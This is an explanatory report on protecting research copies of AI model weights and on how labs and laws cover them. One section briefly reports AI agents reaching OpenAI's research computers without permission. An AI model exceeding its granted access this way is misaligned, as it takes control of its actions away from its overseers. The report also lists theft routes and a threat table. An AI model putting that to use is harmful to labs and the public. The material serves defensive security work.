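# Securing research checkpoints and other copies of model weights inside AI labs

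## What research copies are and why they multiply

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model writes and reasons well. A model has billions of weights, and the largest models have more than a trillion. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access over the internet. The production weights are the copy that serves customers. Any other stored copy or variant of a lab's weights is a research copy, and a working lab has a great many.

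Thieves want model weights because they are expensive to make but cheap to use. A report on protecting weights by the research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals finished weights avoids that cost and needs only computers and the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together). The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the files, and could then run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. All of this is as true of a stolen research copy as of the production copy.

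### The kinds of copy

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. Some checkpoints hold only weights. Others also hold the data needed to resume training exactly where it stopped, chiefly optimiser data, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter (learned number). *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an engineering study of one training system, describes a run that writes both a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming training and about 225 GB of weights for serving and evaluation.

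A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further on new data. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) adapted a general speech-recognition model to Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin in stages. Each later stage started from the best model of the previous one, so the work produced a chain of versions for each language.

An adapter achieves something similar with far less storage. It is a small file of weight changes that works only with the base model it was trained on. For example, a team that wants contracts in one law firm's house style can train an adapter for that style without changing the original weights, so removing the adapter restores the original model.

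Quantised models are compressed copies that store each weight in fewer bits. The document-reading system described in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) runs on one. Its developers converted most of a 16-bit checkpoint to 4-bit and 8-bit formats, and kept only versions that scored within the noise of the original on a test of 1,578 documents. A compressed copy can therefore perform almost as well as the full model.

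Distillation trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained an existing seven-billion-parameter model to imitate its R1 model. The smaller model gained part of R1's ability without containing any of its weights. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists the smaller model at 14.2 GiB, which fits on a well-equipped laptop.

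The last type of copy is the helpful-only model, a variant trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Safety testers use it to measure how much the model knows about dangerous subjects, such as how to make a nerve agent, because it answers as well as it can where the released model would decline. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments with such models as current industry practice and notes that companies do not offer them to the public because of the danger of misuse.

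### One model from pretraining to release

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab, publishes its models together with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes stage by stage how Ai2 made a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in about 56 days, in enough detail to count the copies. Closed labs do not describe their training runs in that much detail.

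Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, took roughly 44 of those days on up to 1,024 GPUs (the processors that do the training). Machines fail often at that scale. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's figures for 54 days of Llama 3 training, in which 419 of 466 interruptions were unexpected. Without saves, a run would have to start over after each interruption, so every large run writes checkpoints at intervals. Olmo 3's pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) at about 8 million per step, or nearly 690,000 steps. Saving every 1,000 steps, for example, would leave close to 690 checkpoints from this stage alone.

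After pretraining the work branches. The table counts only finished models, and leaves out every save made along the way.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B | What Ai2 ran | Finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | One run | 1 |
| Midtraining (selected, higher-quality data) | Two parallel runs, then a merge of the results | At least 3 |
| Long-context extension (longer documents) | One run, then merges | At least 1 |
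| Supervised fine-tuning (worked examples) | Four runs at different learning rates | At least 4 |
| Preference tuning (better and worse answers) | A sweep over learning rates | At least 2 |
| Reinforcement learning (rewards for correct answers) | Final runs over about five days | At least 1 |

That makes at least twelve finished models behind one release. The true number is higher, because the team worked out its recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large one. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the lab resumed the reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days after the release and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. A lab can do that only if it has kept the training state of the released model. The lab also built a chat model from the same base and, at the smaller size, separate experimental versions for mathematics, code and instruction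 following.

Evaluation creates more copies. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes a project in which developers fine-tuned an open model and merged and scored the checkpoints from steps 75, 100, 125 and 158. The step 100 checkpoint solved the most tasks, and the developers released it. The other three were no longer needed after scoring, but someone had to remember to delete them. A second run, for a 4-bit version, left another series of checkpoints.

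Safety research needs intermediate copies too. For *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, the group cbai-eval-awareness repeated the first 100 steps of Ai2's supervised fine-tuning and saved five checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model to trace when it begins to remark that it is being tested. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used 66 checkpoints from two open model families, including eight from three branches that continue from the same earlier checkpoint. Such studies are a good reason to keep old checkpoints, and any deletion policy has to allow for them.

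Each of these files is then duplicated. Fine-tuning, evaluation and serving often run on different clusters from pretraining, and each cluster needs the weights stored nearby. Backup systems copy everything in the folders they cover. Loading software keeps a local cache so that the next start is faster. Recovery systems can add copies in places that a storage inventory would miss. For example, TierCheck, a research prototype that Han and colleagues tested on models of up to 40 billion parameters, keeps recent changes in the memory of the training machine and its neighbour, and moves complete saves to remote storage. As a hypothetical example of how copies multiply, if a lab kept the twelve finished models above in two formats on two clusters, with a backup of each, it would have 12 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 stored copies.

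Some copies are made by accident. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement-learning runs, warns that a folder that looks like shared network storage can actually be on the machine's own disk. The program writes there without an error message, so the file ends up where nobody expects it. People also deliberately put weights in convenient places. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, co-lead of an industry task force on protecting weights, said that researchers' own hardware and laptops still sometimes held weights, though this would probably become less common.

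### How large the copies are

The size of a copy is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes stored for each one. At 16 bits, a parameter takes 2 bytes. In the common arrangement that Han and colleagues describe, a full training checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter: the same 2, plus 4 for a high-precision master copy of the weight and 4 for each of two running averages that the optimiser keeps. The next table illustrates these figures for a model of one trillion parameters and does not describe any lab's actual files.

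| Copy | Calculation | Size | Could an outsider run it as it stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB | Yes, on several large servers |
| Full training checkpoint | 1 trillion × 14 bytes | About 14 TB | Usually only after conversion |
| 4-bit weights | 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes | 0.5 TB, plus a little for scaling factors | Yes, on one large server |
| Adapter with 0.1% as many parameters | 1 billion × 2 bytes | 2 GB | No, it needs the base model |

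Real checkpoints come close to this figure of 14 bytes per parameter. *LLMTailor* (2026) puts a full checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which works out to 14 bytes or more. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 TB for a model of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, where the formula predicts 2.45 TB. The exact multiple depends on the software. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) report 1,863 GiB for a model of 166.7 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter, because their system leaves out the 16-bit copy and rebuilds it on loading. At that rate, the trillion-parameter checkpoint would take 12 TB. Teams outside the richest companies also work with models of this size. The Olmo-core team, for example, ran training configurations of 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs.

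A training checkpoint is awkward to steal and use because it is large and usually split into many fragments, one for each process in the training run. A thief needs every fragment to get the whole model, but converting them into a usable form is then fairly easy. Ai2's training code, for example, includes tools that convert its checkpoints to the standard format that most public software can load.

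Compression helps a thief in two ways. A 0.5 TB file is quicker to move out of a network than the 2 TB 16-bit version, and it fits in the memory of a single server with eight 80 GB GPUs (640 GB in all), where the 16-bit version would need at least four such servers. An adapter is far smaller, but it is useless to a thief who doesn't already have the base model and can't download it publicly. The same size calculations apply to helpful-only and distilled models, and an outsider could run either without conversion if the lab had stored it in a standard format.

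### How many checkpoints open projects publish

The best-known count of research checkpoints comes from Pythia, a family of 16 small models that the research group EleutherAI released for studying training. The team published 154 checkpoints for each model, or 2,464 in all (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023, *Pythia*). They saved each model before training began and then every 1,000 steps, which gave 144 evenly spaced checkpoints, and added ten early ones at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. Older model families had far fewer public checkpoints. The paper lists 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM and two for OPT, based on the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family.

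The newest figure is from Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, which on 30 November 2026 announced 1,707 intermediate checkpoints for five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, an average of 341 per model. Most are again 1,000 steps apart. Post-training also produces a series of checkpoints, though not always a complete one. Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* page offers only the last few because of a fault in the saving process.

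OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other closed labs do not publish their counts, and the figures from open projects are a poor basis for guessing them. Closed labs run more experiments with more staff, which raises the number, but storage costs give them a reason to delete some checkpoints as they go. At 14 TB each, 690 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would fill about 9,700 TB. Some training software deletes checkpoints automatically; the Kenyan speech project kept only the few best-scoring ones from each run. The open projects do show that saving hundreds of checkpoints from one training run is ordinary.

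### When a research copy is more dangerous than the released model, and when it is less

A helpful-only model will assist a thief with requests that the production model refuses. That difference may not last long, because, as Thiergart pointed out, anyone who holds stolen weights can remove a production model's safety training. A helpful-only copy saves the thief that work, as does a base model fresh from pretraining, which has not yet been trained to refuse requests.

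Capability that the lab has not yet released is the more serious concern, because a thief could not easily make up for it by further training a stolen older model. Stix and colleagues collected the public evidence that labs hold back finished models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and completed a voice-cloning system in late 2022 that the public first saw in early 2024. These cases are old, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about what companies run internally. Still, the cases show that a lab's most capable weights may belong to an unreleased model for months at a time.

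Full training checkpoints carry a further risk if a rival developer steals them, because the rival could use the optimiser data to continue the original run smoothly. *LLMTailor* notes that training can become unstable when resumed without this data. A thief who only wants to use the model gains nothing from the extra terabytes of optimiser data.

Many other research copies are worth little to anyone. Pythia's first checkpoint, saved before training, contains random numbers. Small models are weak. The 275-million-parameter Olmicro averages 27.4 on Ai2's own set of benchmarks, and the 2.7-billion-parameter one averages 56.5. Models also go out of date. Pythia's largest model scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. RAND observes that guarding a particular copy of a model achieves nothing once the model's weights are public.

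The fact that a copy is only half-trained is a less reliable reason not to worry about it. It holds early in pretraining, but a late checkpoint, or any checkpoint of a fine-tune that started from a strong model, may be nearly as good as the final model. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, the rejected checkpoint from step 75 still solved 46 of 67 tasks, compared with an average of 52.5 for the one that shipped. A lab that sorts copies into protection levels therefore has to check what each one can do, because a folder of abandoned experiments may contain a copy of its strongest model saved a few hundred steps before training ended.

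## Working out who might take a copy and by what route

How much protection a research copy needs depends on who might want it and how much access they already have. A researcher with a login to the cluster may only have to open a folder, while an outside criminal group has to break in first. In 2024, RAND published a detailed framework for comparing such cases, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

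### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in the class below can. Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a lab needs against the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study on protecting research know-how, uses the same five classes.

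| Class | Size of one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional with their own tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups pursuing low-priority targets | SL2 |
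| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
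| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | The handful of operations that those states care about most | SL5 |

RAND is less confident about the levels towards the bottom of the table. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgement about what might work.

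For research copies, the boundary between SL2 and SL3 matters most. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It includes them at SL3, and its example is a senior member of the research team. A lab that protects its production weights to SL3 but its research clusters only to SL2 has therefore left its research copies undefended against its own staff, perhaps without realizing it.

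RAND counts research among the five settings in which a lab has to protect weights, along with training, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. It uses "research" mainly to mean work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, and excludes experiments on smaller ones. That exclusion is reasonable for models too weak to be worth stealing, but a lab should check that a distilled model is that weak before excluding it.

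RAND defined the classes by people, months and dollars, but AI agents can now do much of the skilled work those budgets were meant to buy. A lone attacker with $10,000 can probably attempt more today than RAND's OC2 description implies. A lab that uses the table should treat the budgets as rough guides and lean towards the higher class when in doubt.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research ideas.

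### The 38 routes in RAND's list

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes someone could use to get closer to a model's weights, in nine groups. The table puts them in plainer words. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Group | Routes |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Known flaws that the lab has not patched; reported flaws with no complete patch; individual zero-days; a large supply of zero-days |
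| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking staff; guessing or cracking passwords; using exposed passwords and keys; widening access already gained |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; bugs in the access control software; getting hold of a secret on which a security protocol depends |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong configuration or a policy that nobody carried out; extra, less secure copies; alternative, less secure ways to log in |
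| AI-specific routes (5) | Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware; deliberate tampering with their supply chain; prompts that cause code to run; model extraction (working out weights from a model's answers); model distillation |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks (3) | Reaching networks that have no internet connection; side channels such as power use or radio emissions; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
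| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive machines; planted portable devices; access to devices elsewhere, such as in a home; defeating locks and cameras; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment the lab uses; outside code in the lab's software; vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate in a job; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation itself approves |

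RAND included a route if it found a real attack that had used it, if several experts vouched for unpublished cases of its use, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to be used. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. A route counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, because a real theft usually combines several routes. Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The other 30 are a concern even for a lab that doesn't plan to resist a foreign intelligence service.

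Some routes threaten certain copies more than others. Extraction and distillation require many queries to a model, so they mainly threaten models that outsiders can query. An outsider who wants a stored checkpoint has to take the file itself. Flaws in machine-learning software directly threaten research clusters. RAND cites attacks through Ray, a framework that many AI companies use to spread work across machines. The attackers compromised models, reached sensitive data and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. RAND also notes four critical flaws that researchers found in MLflow, a platform for tracking experiments and models. Research teams often install such tools for convenience, and the tools may get less scrutiny than the software that serves customers.

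Human intelligence is harder to judge from public evidence. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for. They can pose as campaigners for openness if an employee thinks the lab is too secretive, or as people worried about safety if the employee thinks AI is moving too fast. An employee who would refuse to help a foreign state might agree to help either of these. RAND's experts differed widely on how feasible human and physical attacks were, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

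### Copies that escape monitoring

The route that matters most for research copies is the one RAND calls "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which it groups with ways of bypassing the main security system. A research team might deliberately make a backup or a local working copy that the security team never hears about or never pays to protect. Other copies survive by accident. RAND's examples are checkpoints left over from training and a researcher's copy that was supposed to be temporary. Someone can read such a file unnoticed if nobody knows it exists.

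Wrong configuration, which is also on the list, makes the problem worse. RAND includes in this category any security policy that a company wrote but never put into effect. For example, a lab might tell researchers to delete old checkpoints after 30 days but never set up the job to do it. The checkpoints then stay, without logging, in a shared folder that has been open to the whole research department since it was created. An outsider needs only one researcher's password to take a late checkpoint of the lab's strongest model, however well the lab guards the production copy.

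Ordinary companies have made both mistakes. Uber kept database backups containing user data in a development environment that was less secure than its main systems, and attackers exploited them. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data because an access token, a digital key to cloud storage, gave access to more than its creators intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations that contained passwords and keys. At the sizes given earlier, two full training checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would fit into 38 TB. Neither incident is known to have involved a frontier model's weights, but both show that taking this route requires no unusual skill.

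Unintended disclosure is also fairly common. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 reported breaches in the United States, over 11% of which involved an organisation disclosing information by mistake. The figure covers all kinds of data and organisations, so it is weak evidence of how often AI labs make this error.

The more copies a lab stores, the more likely it is that at least one will leak. Suppose that each of the 96 stored copies in the earlier example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, and that the chances were independent. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁶, or about 9%. These numbers are made up for illustration. In practice, one stolen administrator account could expose many copies at once, and a forgotten copy is more likely to leak than a monitored one. RAND argues that strong security elsewhere does not compensate for a poorly protected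 copy, because a thief can take that one.

### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covers

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a rare published account of the attackers one lab planned for. It describes the ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection that Anthropic activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company considered six attack vectors:

1. Compromise of employee devices, for example through malware, phishing or the theft of a work laptop.
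2. Supply chain attacks on the software, development tools and cloud providers that Anthropic relies on.
3. Physical attacks, including office break-ins and the coercion of employees.
4. Compromise of cloud-hosted infrastructure and services, including misconfigured cloud resources.
5. Privilege escalation, in which someone with limited access extends it until they can reach the weights.
6. Exfiltration, the removal of the data from Anthropic's systems.

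The list follows the stages of an intrusion. The first four vectors are ways to get in, the fifth is a way to reach the weights from there, and the sixth is a way to get the weights out. Extra copies aren't listed separately, and the closest entry is misconfigured cloud resources. A forgotten copy in an open folder can save an intruder a step, because once inside they may not need to extend their access to reach it. A researcher who already works with the weights only has to get them out.

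Anthropic aims to stop hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. For employees, it draws a line between two kinds of insider:

- A **basic insider** has neither standing nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. The standard covers this risk.
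- A **sophisticated insider** has standing access to such systems, or can request time-limited access. The standard leaves this risk out of scope, along with insiders whom a state has compromised.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. A new researcher with a cluster login counts as a sophisticated insider even with no security knowledge, and an expert hacker in the sales department could count as a basic one.

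Most researchers who handle research copies fall on the excluded side of that line. They run code on machines that load the weights when they fine-tune a model, merge checkpoints, compress a model, study its internal workings or test a helpful-only variant directly on the cluster. This work requires standing access to those machines or a way to request it, and either meets the definition. A researcher who only sends prompts through an internal chat tool might still count as a basic insider. Anthropic's report gives no headcount for either group, so "most" is an inference from what the work involves.

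Anthropic still requires two-party control for any employee who needs access to model weights, and it says it will strengthen its insider protections as it prepares for higher security levels. But it doesn't claim that its present controls would stop a determined researcher. RAND's SL3 is more demanding because it covers threats from insiders with significant access. A lab could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

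Anthropic excludes the most capable outside attackers from its standard because the model should not add much to the harm they can already do. That argument is weaker for researchers. A state might gain little from a stolen model, but an angry employee who posts the weights online gives them to everyone, including the criminals and terrorists the standard is meant to stop.

### The recording device at OpenAI

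In a criminal case from October 2026, an employee is accused of trying to record conversations at OpenAI. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), on 30 September OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The complaint alleges that the employee, an engineer, planted it in a room they had no authority to enter. The company then added a camera, which the FBI says filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that the engineer used a workplace software tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, and left a second recorder in a bag elsewhere in the building.

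OpenAI dismissed the engineer, who faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say the engineer planned to fly to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November while in custody, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report based on *The Wall Street Journal*. Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi military rebooked flights for the engineer's family. The defence says this person is a relative by marriage. The complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted the recordings for.

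OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The case is therefore evidence that insider risk is real, but only weak evidence about weight theft. An audio recording can't capture terabytes of weights, but it could reveal where a lab keeps an unreleased model, who approves access to it or a password someone reads aloud. RAND treats eavesdropping as a possible step towards a larger theft. OpenAI can rule out improper access only for the copies whose reads it logged, so a lab depends heavily on its own records after an incident.

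### AI agents as insiders

OpenAI has reported that in July 2026 AI agents reached its research computers without permission, so a lab should count agents among its insiders. Anthropic wrote its 2025 insider definitions with employees in mind, but they are easy to extend to agents. An agent that launches fine-tuning jobs has the same access as a sophisticated insider, whatever its intentions.

An agent can also expose information unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access could show a user material from a need-to-know compartment that the user isn't allowed to open. For research copies, that might mean telling an employee the storage path of a model they weren't supposed to know about. This is harmless if the storage system checks permissions properly, but if the folder is open to everyone, the employee can use the path to get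 to the weights.

### A threat table for one research cluster

The table below applies these ideas to an imaginary cluster where a team fine-tunes and tests an unreleased model. The most exposed copy named in each row is a judgement. A lab should make its own table for each of its clusters, and add a row for any partner that holds copies.

| Attacker | Likely route | Copy most exposed |
|---|---|---|
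| Opportunistic hacker (OC2) | An exposed password or a misconfigured storage folder | Forgotten checkpoints outside monitoring |
| Criminal group or corporate spies (OC3) | Tricking a researcher, then widening the access gained | A compressed or helpful-only model, ready to run |
| Employee without cluster access (basic insider) | A shared folder with permissions that are too broad | A colleague's "temporary" copy |
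| Researcher on the team (sophisticated insider) | Normal access, used for the wrong purpose | The latest checkpoint of the unreleased model |
| AI agent running experiments | Permissions inherited from the job or the person who started it | Any checkpoint that the job can read |
| State intelligence agency (OC4 or OC5) | A recruited employee, a compromised supplier or a stock of zero-days | The full training checkpoint, which would let the state continue the run |

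## Which rules and company commitments cover research copies

A lab's duty to protect research copies depends on which rules and commitments apply to the lab. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers goes furthest, because it requires signatories to keep a register of every place they store unreleased weights. California's law also covers unreleased weights, but it lets each developer choose its own measures. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly refer to "a model" that has reached some level of capability, and rarely mention separate copies. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers monitoring and audits, but does not appear to require them to protect weights.

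### Deploying a model and storing one

Many rules take effect when a developer deploys a model. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. A helpful-only model that safety testers run every day could therefore count as deployed, even though no customer sees it.

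This broader reading does not help with a file that nobody runs. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. An abandoned checkpoint in a backup folder hardly fits that definition, but a thief can copy it as easily as a model in daily use. To cover such files, a rule has to apply to storage or to the weights themselves.

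### Anthropic's policy before and after its 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, covered storage as well as deployment. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the policy's danger thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need stronger ones. The policy's security standards were meant to protect models "throughout their lifecycle, from development to deployment", which appears to include checkpoints, fine-tunes and models that never leave the company.

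The ASL-3 Security Standard applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Models with neither capability fell under the weaker ASL-2 standard, which Anthropic designed to stop most opportunistic attackers. The standards applied regardless of a copy's purpose, so an experimental fine-tune with either capability needed the same protection as a product.

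In its passage on AI research, the policy uses "checkpoint" to mean a milestone in ability, not a saved file. The milestone is doing a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours.

Version 2.2 also changed a footnote to exclude more insiders from the ASL-3 Security Standard, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Earlier versions explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which probably includes most researchers who handle research copies.

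Anthropic had described broader plans in October 2024, including research tools that work without direct access to weights, temporary rather than permanent access, and several clearance levels for staff. These would help protect research copies, but the company called the descriptions non-binding.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy relies on a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out detailed safety goals, and published Risk Reports, which estimate the risk "across all our deployed models", according to Anthropic's summary. The main body of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, no longer has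 a section on the ASL-3 Security Standard. An appendix contains notes on the AI Safety Levels instead.

This makes it harder to tell from the policy alone whether research copies are covered. The phrase "deployed models" might include models that staff use internally, but it describes a stored checkpoint poorly. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3 mention changes to capability thresholds, outside review and risk reporting, but none to the protection of stored copies. Someone assessing Anthropic today should therefore check the latest Roadmap and Risk Report for any commitment on checkpoints and fine-tunes, rather than assume that the "deploy or store" rule still applies.

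### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a system that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The framework also sets security controls for High systems, but it does not specify which stored copies they cover. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI must protect a High checkpoint that it never deploys, though it may well do so.

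The framework covers some models that customers never use, including significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they are a substantial advance in capability. It also covers distilled models and small updates if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. This is a sensible way to treat distillation because a small model's size is a poor guide to what it can do.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, recommends a security level from RAND's five-step scale for each of what the company calls Critical Capability Levels. It recommends SL2, for example, for a model that gives significant help with chemical or biological weapons, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. The company also committed to reviewing safety before large-scale internal use of models that reach its Critical Capability Levels for AI research. The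 framework doesn't specify whether a checkpoint, a helpful-only variant or a fine-tune counts as a separate model for these purposes.

### The gap between becoming capable and being tested

All three companies' policies depend on testing the model. A model's abilities grow throughout training, but a lab runs its full tests only at certain points, so a checkpoint can cross a danger threshold some time before anyone knows.

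Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy shows how long that could take. A model needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model tested that way. Anthropic defined this as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (which combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. The officer in charge of the policy could also order a test. Without that order, a model with three times the effective compute and five months of fine-tuning would not have needed one.

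Anthropic tried to allow for untested checkpoints by leaving a safety margin. The lower standard was acceptable only if a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. When the company could not show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A wide enough margin would keep untested checkpoints below the threshold, but the margin is hard to measure. An earlier version of the policy had required tests with a sixfold scaling buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It judged the risk minimal at the time. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

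Many files can be involved. Suppose a much stronger model trained at Olmo 3's pace of roughly 15,700 steps a day, saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and crossed a danger threshold four days before pretraining ended. By the end of pretraining, the lab would hold about 63 checkpoints above the threshold. If the lab tested only the finished model, all 63 and any backups would have only the weaker protection until that test.

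Some policies shorten the wait. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The EU code requires lighter tests at trigger points the developer defines, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. Neither method identifies the exact moment a model crosses a capability threshold. It is safer to give every checkpoint, starting with the first, the level of protection the lab expects the finished model to need. The lab can relax that protection later if tests show the model is less capable than expected.

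### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect its "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties".

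That wording is useful for research copies because it covers the weights whether or not the company has deployed the model, and because it includes insiders, whom Anthropic's standard partly excludes. However, the law does not define "unreleased". It could mean weights that the company has not made public, which would include every copy of a closed model. It could also mean the weights of a model that has not yet launched, which would leave out old checkpoints of a model already on sale. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, because a thief gains just as much from a copy of a closed model after launch as before it.

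The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which must exceed 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a helpful-only variant or a hazardous fine-tune (one trained on dangerous material, often for a safety test) normally inherits the total of its base model. For other copies the threshold creates problems:

- **Mid-training checkpoints.** In a run that will use 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the checkpoints from the first half have not yet passed the threshold. A company could argue that they aren't frontier models.
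- **Distilled models.** A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of a larger model's output would need about 4 × 10²² operations, more than 2,000 times below the threshold. The law does not specify whether the larger model's compute counts too.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is, since better training methods can produce a capable model with less compute. By the same rule of thumb, Olmo 3's pretraining took about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold.

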